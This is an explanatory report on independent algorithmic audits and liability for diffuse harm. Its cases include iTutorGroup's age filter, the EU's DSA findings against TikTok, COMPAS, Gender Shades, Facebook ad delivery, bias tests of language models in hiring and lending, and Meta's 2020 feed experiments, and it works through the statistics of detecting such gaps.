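# Independent Algorithmic Audits and Liability for Systemic Harm from AI Systems

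## What an algorithmic audit is and what makes a harm systemic

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of an algorithmic system against a stated question or standard, with a reported result. An auditor might ask whether a hiring filter turns away older applicants, or whether a video feed steers teenagers towards material about self-harm. Liability rules determine who pays when such a system does damage. Courts can rarely act on a harm that nobody has measured, and measuring it changes little unless someone is held responsible. How well audits and liability work together depends largely on the kind of harm, and two recent cases lie near opposite ends of the range.

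iTutorGroup, a group of companies that sold English lessons to students in China, recruited tutors in the United States through an online application form. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2023), the group programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and so turned away more than 200 qualified people. One applicant ran what amounted to a small experiment. She entered her real date of birth and got an immediate rejection. About a day later, as HR Dive reported from the agency's complaint, she sent in identical details with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants, which comes to about $1,800 each at most if they share it equally.

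In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the act. The finding covers the video app's endless scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender system, the software that picks the next video. The Commission said TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, including the time minors spend on the app at night (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In November the Commission added a preliminary finding about the "For You" feed, and TikTok can still contest that finding (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit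 holes’*, 2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that a feed like this reduces each user's sleep by two minutes a night. No user would notice, but 45 million users would together lose 1.5 million hours of sleep every night.

### Audits, evaluations and impact assessments

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards set in advance. "Evaluation" is a broader term for any measurement of what a system does, including the test scores a company publishes with a new model. It doesn't require an independent evaluator or a preset standard. For example, an evaluation might show that a filter rejects 30% of applicants over 55. An auditor would also check and report whether that rate is higher than the rate for younger applicants with the same qualifications, or whether it breaks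 a particular law.

In an impact assessment, a company or public body writes down, before launching a system, the harms it expects and what it will do about them. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), a legal study of AI's effects on society, proposes mandatory assessments for AI, modeled on those EU law already requires for projects likely to affect the environment. A public authority that wanted to use an AI system in its decisions would publish its assessment before designing or buying the system, and anyone with an interest could comment.

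The DSA combines risk assessments with outside audits. The largest platforms must assess their own risks at least once a year, and before they release any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Outside auditors then check whether the platforms have met their legal duties, which is called a compliance audit. Auditors often work from documents, interviews and samples. A compliance audit differs from a direct test of the system, so a platform could in principle pass one even if nobody had measured how its feed affects users' sleep.

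Neither kind of audit requires understanding the system's inner workings. Verma and colleagues distinguish three properties that people often confuse. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. Explainability means that people can follow how the system reaches its decisions. Auditability means that the system and the processes around it can be independently checked against a standard, even if the system is opaque. The iTutorGroup applicant could test the software without an explanation of how it worked, by changing one input and observing the output.

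### Who audits, and whom

A company's own staff carry out internal audits. They have the best access and can catch a fault before release. But outsiders tend not to believe them because, according to Verma and colleagues, organisations run their internal audits in very different ways and seldom share the results. An independent auditor works outside the audited company. Some independent audits are commissioned, so the company hires and pays the auditor, as with the audits that the DSA requires. Others are adversarial, with journalists, academics or campaigners testing a system without the company's money and often without its consent. In a well-known example, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and reported bias against defendants of colour.

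An auditor paid by the company under audit gets access to the system, but the payment puts the auditor's independence in doubt. An adversarial auditor is more clearly independent but has less access, and usually has to wait until the system is in use, by which time some of the harm has happened.

It also matters whether the developer's or the operator's conduct is being examined. The developer is the company that builds a system or model. The operator, which many laws call the deployer, is the company or public body that uses it. According to the EEOC, iTutorGroup programmed the age limits into software it used for its own hiring, so there was little question which company to pursue. When an employer instead licenses a filter from a software vendor, the employer knows whom it rejected but not why, and the vendor may know how the filter ranks people without knowing who was rejected.

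### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes types of harm by whose interest is set back. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of individual harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm is damage to an interest held by society as a whole, beyond the sum of those individual harms.

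Smuha's main example is a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. A person whom the system treats unfairly suffers individual harm, and all the people of colour subjected to it suffer collective harm. But everyone, whatever their skin colour and whether or not a camera ever scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. On her account, some harm would remain even if the operator fully compensated every mistreated person. She finds the same structure in the manipulation of voters through targeted messages, where the interest is democracy, and in the use of opaque software for official decisions, where it is the rule of law.

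In Smuha's terms, the sleep example is mostly collective harm, since 45 million people each suffer a small setback of two lost minutes. In practice it behaves like societal harm, because no single setback is worth anyone's attention. The term "systemic harm" covers both kinds. It means harm to a population or an institution that arises from a system's scale and that no one can reduce to a few identifiable injuries. The law struggles with lost sleep because each victim has lost too little, and with damage to an election because the thing harmed is not a person.

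"Systemic risk" is a narrower, legal term. The DSA does not define it in the abstract. Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the EU, instead lists four groups of risk that the largest platforms must assess:

- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, including human dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
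- actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- actual or foreseeable negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being.

These duties apply only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and that the Commission has designated as very large. They do not cover a hiring filter on an employer's own website. Lost sleep would come under the fourth group, and the law's preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Under the preamble, platforms should weigh severity and probability, and may consider how many people a risk could affect and how hard it would be to reverse. The preamble gives no figure at which a small effect on many people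 becomes serious enough. The list does not follow Smuha's categories, since it treats both one person's mental health and the conduct of an election as systemic risks. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" instead means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### Why ordinary remedies fail when harm is diffuse

The ordinary remedy for harm is a claim by the injured person. That person must know they have been injured, have lost enough to make a claim worthwhile, and be able to identify the cause of the injury.

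The first obstacle to a claim is often that people don't know enough to bring one. Most of the applicants iTutorGroup's software turned away presumably saw only a rejection. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem, in which people cannot see how a system works, or sometimes even that an organisation is using one. Even if they find out, their loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, which she calls the threshold problem. If two minutes of sleep a night were worth €3 a year to each of 45 million users, the total would be €135 million, but no sensible person would sue over €3. Users may also have agreed to the practice in exchange for a service they like. Their consent does not cover other people affected by the practice, but it can weaken a case that someone else brings on the users' behalf.

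Responsibility is also spread across many contributors. The phone, several competing apps, a late shift and a noisy street could each play a part in poor sleep. Smuha describes this "many hands" problem at three levels: components interact inside a system, staff share decisions inside an organisation, and many organisations run similar systems at once. Each contribution may be harmless on its own. The damage may also appear only after years of repetition, which makes it even harder to trace.

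The baseline is probably the hardest part. To say that a feed made people sleep worse, one has to know how the same people would have slept without it. The iTutorGroup applicant had her baseline within a day, but hundreds of studies of social media have not produced a clean one. *Social Media Use and Sleep Quality in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Ndubisi, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) covered ten earlier reviews with at least 998,552 participants and found a small but consistent association between social media use and worse sleep. It could not determine the direction of the association, since people who sleep badly may simply spend more of the night online. Among Norwegian university students, *How and when screens are used* (2025) linked each extra hour of screen time in bed to 24 minutes less sleep. Yet the students who used only social media in bed slept longer, on average, than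 those who did other things on their screens.

An experiment can in principle separate cause from coincidence. Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025), in *Causal effects of social media use*, randomly assigned 67 students either to limit social media to 30 minutes a day for two weeks or to carry on as usual, and tracked their phone use and sleep. The limit brought no measurable benefit. This is weak evidence of safety, because a trial of this size could easily miss a change of a few minutes in sleep, and the dispute is about effects of that size across a whole population. The trial also did not test the Commission's complaint, which concerns particular design features. Testing it would require comparing the app with a version without endless scroll or autoplay, and the company is best placed to do that.

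These gaps affect how companies behave before any harm occurs. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) argues that organisations building AI systems have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of diffuse societal harm. Economists call such costs externalities, and factory smoke is the textbook example. Heidi Lund of Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) describes a further difficulty in the Board's *Collective Societal Risks*. Much of the influence that AI systems have on behaviour comes from lawful choices about ranking, recommendation and nudging, while EU rules focus on individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality. If harm must be wrongful, as in Smuha's definition, someone must first explain what was wrong with a lawful design.

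Individual rights can still be of some use here. Smuha cites the 2019 Urgenda case, in which Dutch judges relied on human rights to order the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She doubts this is a general solution, because courts typically still ask for proof of individual harm. Joining many small claims in one lawsuit addresses the cost of suing but does not supply the missing baseline.

### Liability after harm and regulation before it

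Liability applies after someone suffers a loss and brings a claim. The responsible party pays, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make others careful. Regulation sets duties in advance and applies them whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. The Commission can show that TikTok assessed its risks badly without identifying a teenager who lost sleep. It can demand changes to the design and impose a fine of up to 6% of the parent company's worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker puts ByteDance's reported revenue target for 2025 at up to $186 billion, so the maximum fine could be around $11 billion. However, such a fine goes to public funds and does not compensate users.

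Regulators have to predict which harms will matter, and courts have to reconstruct what happened, but both may lack the information they need. Smuha leans towards prevention, drawing an analogy with environmental law, which lets members of the public challenge certain official decisions without showing that they were personally harmed. She concedes that the analogy has limits, since an oil spill is far easier to measure than an erosion of the rule of law. In practice the two approaches mix. The iTutorGroup settlement paid the rejected applicants and required anti-discrimination training and at least five years of monitoring by the EEOC.

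The main choice in liability is between negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the loss, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. For example, an employer that tests its filter properly, finds nothing wrong, and later learns that the filter has been rejecting qualified people may owe nothing under negligence but would have to pay under strict liability. Discrimination law has its own rules, so this example only illustrates the principle. Audits matter more under negligence, because a company that received a report of the fault and carried on will find it hard to argue that it took reasonable care.

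The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It normally lies with the claimant, who in a US civil case must usually show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. Lawmakers can shift it, for instance by presuming fault unless the company disproves it. Shifting the burden can decide a case when the company holds all the records. Strict liability removes only the dispute over whether the company took enough care, so a user claiming for lost sleep would still have to prove the loss and its cause.

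Getting from a suspected harm to a remedy therefore takes several steps. Someone must measure the harm, which requires access to the system or its data. The auditor must be credible enough for a court or regulator to rely on the result. There must be a party whom the law can hold liable, and proof that this party's system caused the loss. The remedy comes last, and may be compensation, a fine or an order to change the product. In the iTutorGroup case, one applicant handled measurement and access in about a day by applying with two different dates of birth, because the application form was open to anyone. Researchers studying social media and sleep are still working on the measurement.

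## Measuring unequal treatment from outside the system

The iTutorGroup applicant who applied twice with different dates of birth had in effect run a small audit study, a method that economists at the US housing department developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. To study hiring, researchers send employers pairs of made-up résumés that match in everything but one detail, often a name that suggests the applicant's race, and compare the replies. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

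Paired applications differ in only one detail, so a consistent gap in the replies must come from that detail. This makes them the strongest outside evidence that a name or an age affects a decision. However, a name can suggest class as well as race, and the experiment ends at the callback, so it can't show who would have got the job. One pair is also rarely enough. It was enough against iTutorGroup because the software applied a fixed age limit, but most employers and algorithms are less predictable.

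### Five designs for auditing a platform

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed adapting the audit study to online platforms and described five ways to do it, only the first of which requires seeing the platform's code.

A code review, in which the auditor reads the program, would expose an explicit rule such as iTutorGroup's age limits, but few discriminatory programs contain a line that mentions race or sex. An algorithm's behavior also depends on its input data. Reddit published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed publicly about what it did. Publishing code can also help spammers, so one proposal would have trusted experts hold it in confidence.

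In user surveys, researchers ask people what a platform showed them, or collect their search results with permission. This captures personalised results that outsiders couldn't otherwise see. But people misremember, and volunteers may not resemble other users. If poorer users report worse results, researchers can't tell from the survey whether the platform treated them differently or they searched for different things.

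In scraping, a script sends a site many requests and saves the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used scraping to count 76,897 categories of film on Netflix. The method suits public information such as prices and listings, but it is little help in measuring how a platform treats different kinds of people, because the script doesn't pose as any particular kind of user.

Auditors can pose as users through automated test accounts, or "sock puppets". They can create two accounts that differ only in stated age and compare what each receives, following the same logic as paired applications. The accounts can also take on traits that volunteers may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. However, platforms usually forbid such accounts, and Sandvig and colleagues feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which courts have since read more narrowly. A scripted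 account may also behave unlike a real person, in which case its feed may not show how the platform treats real users.

An auditor can recruit paid or volunteer testers to run chosen searches and hand over the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, largely because having a person use a website normally carries less legal risk than having a script do the same thing. This design costs more and gives the auditor less control over what each tester does.

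### How many cases an auditor needs

If a hiring filter passes 30% of men and 24% of women, its impact ratio is 0.80 (24 divided by 30), meaning women pass at four-fifths of the men's rate. Since 1978, US agencies have, as a rule of thumb, treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. New York City's hiring-audit law also uses impact ratios.

The ratio doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance. If 200 men and 200 women applied, the filter passed 60 men and 48 women. The usual test divides the gap in pass rates, 0.06, by its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The overall pass rate is 27%, so the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73 × 2/200), or 0.0444, and z is about 1.35. Researchers normally require a z of at least 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone would produce about one time in 20. A filter that treated men and women alike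 would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

With 2,000 people in each group and the same pass rates, z rises to about 4.3, and the odds of a fluke fall to roughly one in 50,000. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size needs about 855 people per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06² ≈ 855

The 0.84 accounts for the 80% chance of detecting the gap. Rare outcomes need far larger samples. If the filter passed only 2% of men and 1.6% of women, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the auditor would need more than 17,000 people per group. A small employer can therefore fall below four-fifths by chance, and a large employer can meet the threshold even when the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. For example, pass rates of 30% and 27% give a ratio of 0.90, but with 10,000 applicants per group,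 z is 4.7.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

To audit COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The scores draw on 137 questions, and Northpointe, the tool's developer, kept the exact calculation secret, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*.

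Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk, which are its false positive rates for the two groups. Northpointe answered that a rating meant much the same for both races, and ProPublica's own figures gave this some support: 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a higher-risk rating did reoffend. These percentages are positive predictive values (PPVs). A score is calibrated if a given score implies the same chance of reoffending in every group, and equal PPV is a simple version of that.

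Both sides had their numbers right, and in 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the algebra that explains how. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, and let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Among N people, the tool correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

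FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 others, which is 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 others, about 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

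Forcing the error rates to match creates a gap between the groups in how often the flags are right. If the second group also had a false positive rate of 40%, the tool would wrongly flag 280 people there, and only 39% of its flags would be right. No adjustment can equalise all three measures unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Someone has to decide which inequality matters more, and an auditor who hasn't named a measure in advance can use the same table to show either bias or fairness.

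*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which inflated the base rate of reoffending within two years from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but barely affects the false positive rates, because those count only people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. A deeper problem is that the records show arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded base rate is too high, and reanalyzing the data will not reveal it.

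Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis and kept selling the tool. The clearest official change came in Wisconsin, where the state Supreme Court ruled in July 2016 that judges could keep using COMPAS scores but that reports containing them must carry warnings. One warning is that studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders as high risk too often.

### Gender Shades

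Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. They then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and got these error rates:

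| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall the products were right 88% to 94% of the time, so a customer who saw only those figures would have had no reason to worry. Because poorer photographs from some of the African parliaments could have skewed the results, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which were sharp and consistently lit. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

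The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public did, and all three released new versions within 190 days. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. IBM had advertised an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only guesses its software made with at least 99% confidence, but the retest found 17%. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The contrast with the three companies named in the first audit suggests that public naming made a difference, though nobody had measured Amazon's earlier version.

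The audit also changed what the US government measured. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the standards agency NIST had tested face recognition products for years without checking for demographic differences. When it checked in 2019, it found that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white people. In June 2020, amid protests over racial justice, IBM left the face recognition market, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Microsoft later announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that from 21 June 2022 new customers could no longer use its software to infer gender.

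Few audits have had this much effect. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators and law firms, and concluded that only some audits led to the accountability their authors wanted.

### Facebook's ad delivery

Advertisers on Facebook choose which users are eligible to see an ad. Facebook's software then selects which of those users to show it to, partly by predicting who will respond. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues audited that second step by running their own ads. They reversed the design of a paired application by keeping the target audience fixed and varying the ad.

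Researchers bought job ads on Facebook with the same budget and target audience. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs, 90% men and 72% white for lumber jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used public voter records from North Carolina, which list race, to build an audience of Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, and then looked at where Facebook had shown the ads.

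Users might have caused the skew themselves by clicking on some ads more than others. To test this, the researchers made the images in some ads almost entirely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery was still skewed, which means that Facebook's automated reading of the images caused at least part of the skew.

Shortly before the study appeared, Facebook settled lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers of jobs, housing and credit from targeting people by age, gender or postcode. Ali and colleagues hadn't used any of those options, so the settlement did not fix the problem they had found. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the company, by then called Meta, built a system that compares the people who see a housing ad with the people eligible to see it and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. Meta later extended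 the system to job and credit ads.

A company could still argue that fewer women are qualified for lumber work. In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed that argument by pairing ads for jobs with the same requirements. One pair advertised delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Facebook's ad delivery was still skewed by gender, but they found no such skew on LinkedIn.

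### Language models as recruiters and lenders

Language models have made paired tests cheap. Gao and colleagues had 14 models decide whether to offer a phone interview to each candidate in 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair differed only in that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it accepted only the white-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, about the same as the 2.1-point gap that human recruiters showed in a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

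An audit's result can depend on the question it puts to the model. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1% to 2.8%. But the two versions also differed in wording. For example, a man might be described as a "technical lead" and a woman as a "people manager". When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect.

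The format of a test can also change its result. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models that had to pick one of two candidates mostly picked whichever came first, producing an impact ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. The disparity disappeared once the models could declare a tie. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) put 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic trait, perhaps more. When the candidates differed only in name, the models usually recognised the request as a fairness test, so a test this obvious may miss unequal treatment.

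Lending looks worse, at least for small models. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four models 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Each model received every application twice, once as recorded and once with the data of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered copies. The ratio of the two approval rates, known as the impact ratio, is about 0.69.

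Another model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in its explanations. When it denied both versions of a New York application from a Hispanic neighbourhood, it listed "other", a reason an applicant can do little with, for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably narrow the gap. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

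### What a measured gap leaves open

A paired test shows that the changed detail affected the result, but not why. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their data contained no credit scores, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they lacked better information. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that skin colour might be a proxy for face shapes or styles that were rare in the training photographs. The right repair depends on the cause. A lender could delete the neighbourhood field, while a face recognition company might need new training data. Pass rates from real hiring, like the 30% and 24% above, reveal even less about cause, because the applicants may differ in qualifications.

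The size of a gap does not determine whether it is legal, either. US employment law distinguishes deliberate discrimination from neutral practices with unequal effects, which an employer can defend by showing that they are related to the job. A practice with a ratio of 0.70 can therefore be lawful, and a filter that openly uses race can be unlawful even at 0.95. Lenders must also give specific reasons for a denial, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that an unexplained "other" comes close to breaching this duty, even where approval rates match. Whether the employer or the vendor would be liable for a biased filter is a separate question, now before a federal court in *Mobley v. Workday*.

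Results can also change once a system is in use. An employer writes its own instructions and may show the model 50 candidates at once, and a recruiter may overrule the model. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results do not certify any deployed system as fair or unfair. The mortgage models were smaller than the ones lenders are likely to use, and no loan officer reviewed their decisions. A reviewer might catch the bias, or might trust the software and pass the bias on. An auditor would have to compare the model's recommendations with the final decisions to find out which happens, and normally only the lender has both.

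## Measuring effects on a whole society

A paired application includes its own comparison, but nobody can compare a whole country with the same country without a video app. To show that a system caused harm to society, and not just what the system shows people, an auditor has to answer four questions, each harder than the one before.

| Step | Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What did real users see? | Recordings of real users' feeds and, in part, test accounts and samples of posts |
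| Individual effect | Did it change the people who saw it? | Experiments that assign users to different feeds at random |
| Aggregate effect | What happens when everyone's feed changes? | Experiments on whole communities, and natural experiments |
| Comparison | How would society look with a different system, or none? | Models built on the other three kinds of evidence |

The compliance audits that the DSA requires mainly examine exposure. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) recommends that auditors check samples of posts for each type of risk. A sample from before moderation shows what people tried to post, and a sample from afterwards shows what users could have seen. Either sample might show, for example, that 2% of videos encourage self-harm, but not how many people those videos reached or how they affected viewers.

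### Test accounts and rabbit holes

A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that narrows towards extreme or distressing material. The Commission alleges that TikTok's "For You" feed creates them. Auditors look for rabbit holes with automated test accounts. For example, they might create an account for a fictional 13-year-old, have it linger on sad videos, and record what the feed recommends next.

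The result depends heavily on how auditors set up a scripted account. A new account has no history, so the recommender can respond only to the script's behaviour. A script that watches every sad video to the end and skips everything else sends a far more uniform signal than a teenager who also likes football and cooking. On platforms built around following, an account that follows nobody is a poor stand-in for a real one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the accounts people follow largely determine what they see, even when an algorithm orders the posts.

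Session length matters because the recommender keeps learning while the script runs. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) recorded how 1,256 Americans used X in a desktop browser. The median user spent 19 minutes a day there and saw 94 posts, so a script that runs for five hours fits about 16 days of such use into one session. The mean was 44 minutes, more than twice the median, which means that a minority of users spent far longer on the site than most, and the script may still resemble some of them.

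Researchers can therefore use test accounts to prove that a rabbit hole exists, but not to measure how many people go down it. David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to arrive on YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites. He may well be right, but if this happened to one in a thousand users of a platform with 45 million, it would affect 45,000 people. To find the real rate, researchers have to record real users' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues recorded feeds by paying X users to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feed.

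### The Meta experiments of 2020

Several teams of academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test whether feeds changed people's politics during the 2020 US presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users, about 23,000 of them on Facebook, to either the usual algorithmic feed or one that listed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

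People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But the researchers found no significant change in their political knowledge, views on issues, or affective polarization, which is the gap between how people feel about their own party and about the other one.

Over the same three months, Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, showing some of them less content from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). They surveyed participants twice beforehand and three times during the experiment, and affective polarization did not fall. Another team removed reshared posts from people's feeds and detected no change in their beliefs or opinions.

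The dispute that followed was about the comparison group, the users who kept the algorithmic feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the Facebook feed around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group got those changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, they estimated that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

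The public knows little about most of the 63 changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. For example, the more confident Facebook's software was that a post contained hate speech or incitement, the more Facebook demoted it, so a post rated 70% likely to break the rules would lose 70% of its distribution. Facebook withdrew such measures in early December, after it stopped demoting posts with voter-fraud keywords on 30 November. The "usual" feed in the experiment may therefore have changed between October and November, and again by mid-December.

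Guess and colleagues reported that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is about 59. Without a 24% cut from emergency measures, it would have been about 78 (59.1 divided by 0.76), which is still lower than the chronological feed's. On these figures, the measures account for a little under half of the gap. This is only a rough estimate, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their periods don't match exactly.

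Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and replied that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their defence is fair, but the experiment still made its comparison with Facebook's feed in late 2020, so it is weaker evidence about the feed in an ordinary year. Bagchi and colleagues also noted that researchers register their plans in advance, while platforms can change an algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

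### How small an effect an experiment can detect

"No significant change" means no change big enough for the experiment to pick out from chance. To compare different outcomes, researchers express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. With the same 1.96 and 0.84 as in the hiring example, the number of people needed in each arm (each group under comparison) to detect an effect of d standard deviations with 80% probability is:

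n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.01 requires about 157,000 people per arm. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Surveying people beforehand reduces it, because researchers can then subtract some of the differences that already existed. If answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which brings it down to about 57,000 per arm.

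Guess and colleagues planned their experiment to detect effects on affective polarization of 0.032 standard deviations or more. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that affective polarization in the US grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, an average of 0.026 a year. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as an average year's growth.

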